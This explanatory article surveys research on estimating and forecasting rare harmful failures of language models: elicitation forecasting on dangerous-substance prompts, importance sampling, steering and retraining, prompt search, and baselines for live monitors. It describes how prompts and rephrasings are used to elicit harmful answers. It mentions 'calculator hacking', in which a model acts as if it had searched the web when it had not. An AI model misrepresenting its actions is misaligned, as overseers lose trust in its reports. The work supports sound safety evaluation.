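The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to get information about it. Jones and colleagues calculated how likely each of four models was to respond with one fixed sentence containing that information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and compared each forecast with the actual maximum.

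The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 20 with 1,000.

For comparison, the researchers tried a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts. Its average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a company to release a model it should have fixed. The log-normal method probably does worse because most of the scores it fits come from ordinary prompts, which provide little information about the worst ones.

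They also forecast the chance of at least one bad response across a whole deployment, which can be high even when no single prompt is likely to fail. A million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. When made from 1,000 test prompts, these forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the log-normal method.

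Relying on a fixed sentence is a weakness, because a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term anywhere in the response. The average error for the worst prompt was only a factor of about 1.5. But so few samples would usually miss behavior much rarer than one in 500, so this experiment covered a much narrower range of probabilities.

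None of the forecasts went beyond 1,000 times the size of the test. Forecasting a day of traffic on the imaginary service from 1,000 prompts would mean extending the line by a factor of 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking this would be too expensive.

### Importance sampling

Measuring a very small elicitation probability by direct sampling takes many responses. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws them from an altered model that fails often. To correct for the alteration, it weights each failing response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A service makes the same correction when it samples suspicious conversations more heavily.

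Suppose a model fails on one prompt once in 10,000 responses, and the failures take two forms.

| Response | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failure A | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Failure B | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |
| Harmless | 99.99% | 50% | 2 |

About 500 of every 1,000 responses from the altered model are failures. Each counts as 0.0002 of a failure, so together they count as 0.1. Dividing that by the 1,000 responses gives the correct rate, one in 10,000. Direct sampling would need about 10 million responses to be as precise.

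The altered model has to produce every form of the failure often enough to show up in a test run. If it produced form A in half its responses but form B in only one in 10,000, about nine runs in ten would contain no B and give an estimate around 20% too low. Most of the other runs would contain a single B, and its weight of 0.2 would make the estimate almost three times the true value.

False flags also greatly inflate the estimate. Harmless responses have a weight of 2 in this example, so if the judge wrongly flags one, the estimate rises by 0.2 percentage points, 20 times the true rate. Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed, but the judge still has to be extremely accurate.

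### Altering the model

Angell and colleagues alter their model by steering. They take the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and add it to that activity while the model writes. On the 313 harmful requests, steering needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling to produce about the same estimates. About 500 responses were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000. The comparison is rough for the rarest failures, because direct sampling used 10,000 responses per request, which would have included only about one failure at that rate.

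Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model's weights to make the failure more common. They add a penalty to discourage the model from concentrating on a few forms of the failure, as happens with A and B above. They tested more than 300 events as rare as one in a billion on two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. These were events whose true rates they could establish separately, such as the appearance of particular tokens.

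For token events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting training. With 128 responses per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. That margin is wide, but 128 direct samples would almost certainly have contained no events. It is less clear how well the method would work for a failure such as an agent deleting important data, because someone would first have to find a training signal that leads toward the failure.

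In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate the rate of failures that extra training has made rare. They compare the model's token probabilities before and after that training, then shift them in the opposite direction, past those of the original model, until failures are common. They measure the failure rate at that point and how fast it changes, then extrapolate back to the trained model's failure rate.

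Reichherzer and colleagues ran one test on Qwen3-8B, trained to write code that compares secret tokens safely. The model failed if it wrote an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information. Two thousand direct samples typically contained no failures, whereas 1,024 samples from the amplified model contained 124. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needed up to about 1,000 labeled responses to estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. The researchers also tried importance sampling on the same responses. It was more accurate when failures took a single form, but it was sometimes far off when they took several.

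### Keeping the original model

Other methods save effort by choosing which responses to continue. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause many responses partway through and use the model's internal activity to group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. They copy responses in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. If a partial response has a weight of 0.001, ten copies of it get 0.0001 each. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If the company later changes its definition of a failure, it can reuse the same responses.

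In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut a complete response at a random point and let the model write a new ending. They accept or reject the new version by a rule that favors extreme responses, and repeat this many times. They tested a model that writes children's stories, and one of their rare events was a very hard-to-read story. Many of the most extreme stories were nonsense that repeated one syllable dozens of times.

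The conference's lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* says that 8 million generations were enough to study stories with an estimated frequency of one in 100 trillion. That rate is too low to check by direct sampling. Some estimates for very rare events changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the number of steps, so those estimates are probably right only to the order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with known rates below about one in 100,000, it found none. The method also needs a score that rises gradually as a response gets closer to failure, and many failures have no obvious score of this kind.

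### Searching over prompts

A failure can also be rare because few prompts cause it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) study school math problems that models answer with more than 99.9% accuracy. They turned each problem into a template with about 100,000 versions by changing its names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. On one template, 82% of a small OpenAI model's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7.

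The method learns which template values cause errors, samples those more often and reweights the results. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. On another template, it needed 4 to 16 times fewer, depending on how many answers were combined by majority vote. Two models that looked nearly perfect on that template had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. Ordinary conversations don't come as templates with known answers, so this approach suits narrow, repetitive tasks better than a general assistant.

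*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no template and no access to the model's internals. The method generates random prompts from another model's vocabulary and searches for extremely long or repetitive responses. It keeps the worst 10% of prompts, makes variations that are at least as bad, and repeats the process.

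With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the worst 10% of the first prompts led to responses of at least 878 tokens. The cutoff rose to 1,719 tokens in the next round and 8,118 in the one after. In the final round, about 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is therefore

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.335=0.000335$$

or about one in 3,000, from 3,700 model runs. For GPT-5.4, the rate was about 1.3%. Estimates for one model changed by up to a factor of 100 when a different vocabulary generated the prompts. Eshra and colleagues say that their results aren't estimates of how often the behavior happens in deployment.

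### Who can use each method?

| Study | What it searches | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt |
| Kim and colleagues | Prompts | Responses, plus templates with known answers |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts | Responses only |
| Dorman and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | Responses, and a way to continue a partial one |
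| Liu and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | Internal activity, and a way to continue a partial response |
| Angell and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | Model weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Responses to one prompt | Model weights, and the ability to retrain them |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Responses to given prompts | Full token probabilities before and after training |

A company can use all of these methods on its own models, but outsiders studying a closed model are mostly limited to those that need only responses. To forecast a failure rate across traffic, the company also has to combine the two kinds of search, because a precise rate for one prompt is little help in predicting the rate for another. Angell and colleagues did this on a small scale. They estimated the risk of 7,725 reworded requests, then applied an extreme-value method to 30% of them to forecast the highest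 risks among the rest. The forecasts were reliable.

### When the traffic changes

These forecasts hold only for the kinds of prompts that the testers sampled. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the target, one request's chance of a harmful answer rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. At that higher probability, a user who wants a harmful answer and sends the request 1,000 times has a 78% chance of getting at least one.

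Williams and colleagues reduced this problem by testing new OpenAI models on recent ChatGPT conversations, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the live rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the live rate was 35.2.

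Most of the largest errors, including that miss, came mainly from differences between the test setup and the live service, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in the traffic. Without those setup differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But these models had fairly similar uses, and Williams and colleagues warn that a major new capability could change people's requests much more.

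A forecast also has to be more accurate than assuming the new model will fail as often as the old one. The forecasts met this standard in only 11 of 20 categories. They met it in 8 of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by at least half, and those are the changes a company most needs to know about.

### Using a forecast as a starting baseline

A live monitor needs a baseline on the day of release, before the new model has any history. Suppose tests forecast 10 failures a day on the imaginary service, but the forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If the operators treat it as exact, 20 or more failures on the first day will look very alarming, because at that rate chance alone would produce that many only once in about 290 days.

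The operators can allow for this by treating the forecast as a small amount of past data, such as two failures in 0.2 days. The average is still 10 a day, but the true rate now has a 95% chance of being between about 1 and 28. The chance of twenty or more failures on the first day is 11%, which is too high for that count to justify an alarm. The chance of forty or more is about 0.5%, so that count would justify investigating whether the forecast was wrong or the live model is behaving differently from the one in the tests.

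After $k$ failures in $d$ days, the updated baseline is

$$\frac{2+k}{0.2+d}$$

With 100 failures in the first five days, the baseline is 19.6 a day, almost the same as the live average of 20. The forecast affects the baseline for much longer when failures are rarer. If the forecast is 0.1 a day, the same two failures represent 20 days of data. After 30 days without a failure, the baseline is 2/50, or 0.04 a day. Live data alone would give zero, which is no use as a baseline.

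The baseline must also match what the monitor counts. If the detector catches 80% of failures and reviewers remove the false flags, a forecast of 10 failures a day means a baseline of 8 detected failures a day.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A service could calculate elicitation probabilities for a sample of live prompts, track the highest ones, and estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. Because the prompts are current, the forecast would adapt as the traffic changed. A rise in the highest probabilities could also warn operators before the first failure, which a count of failures can't do.
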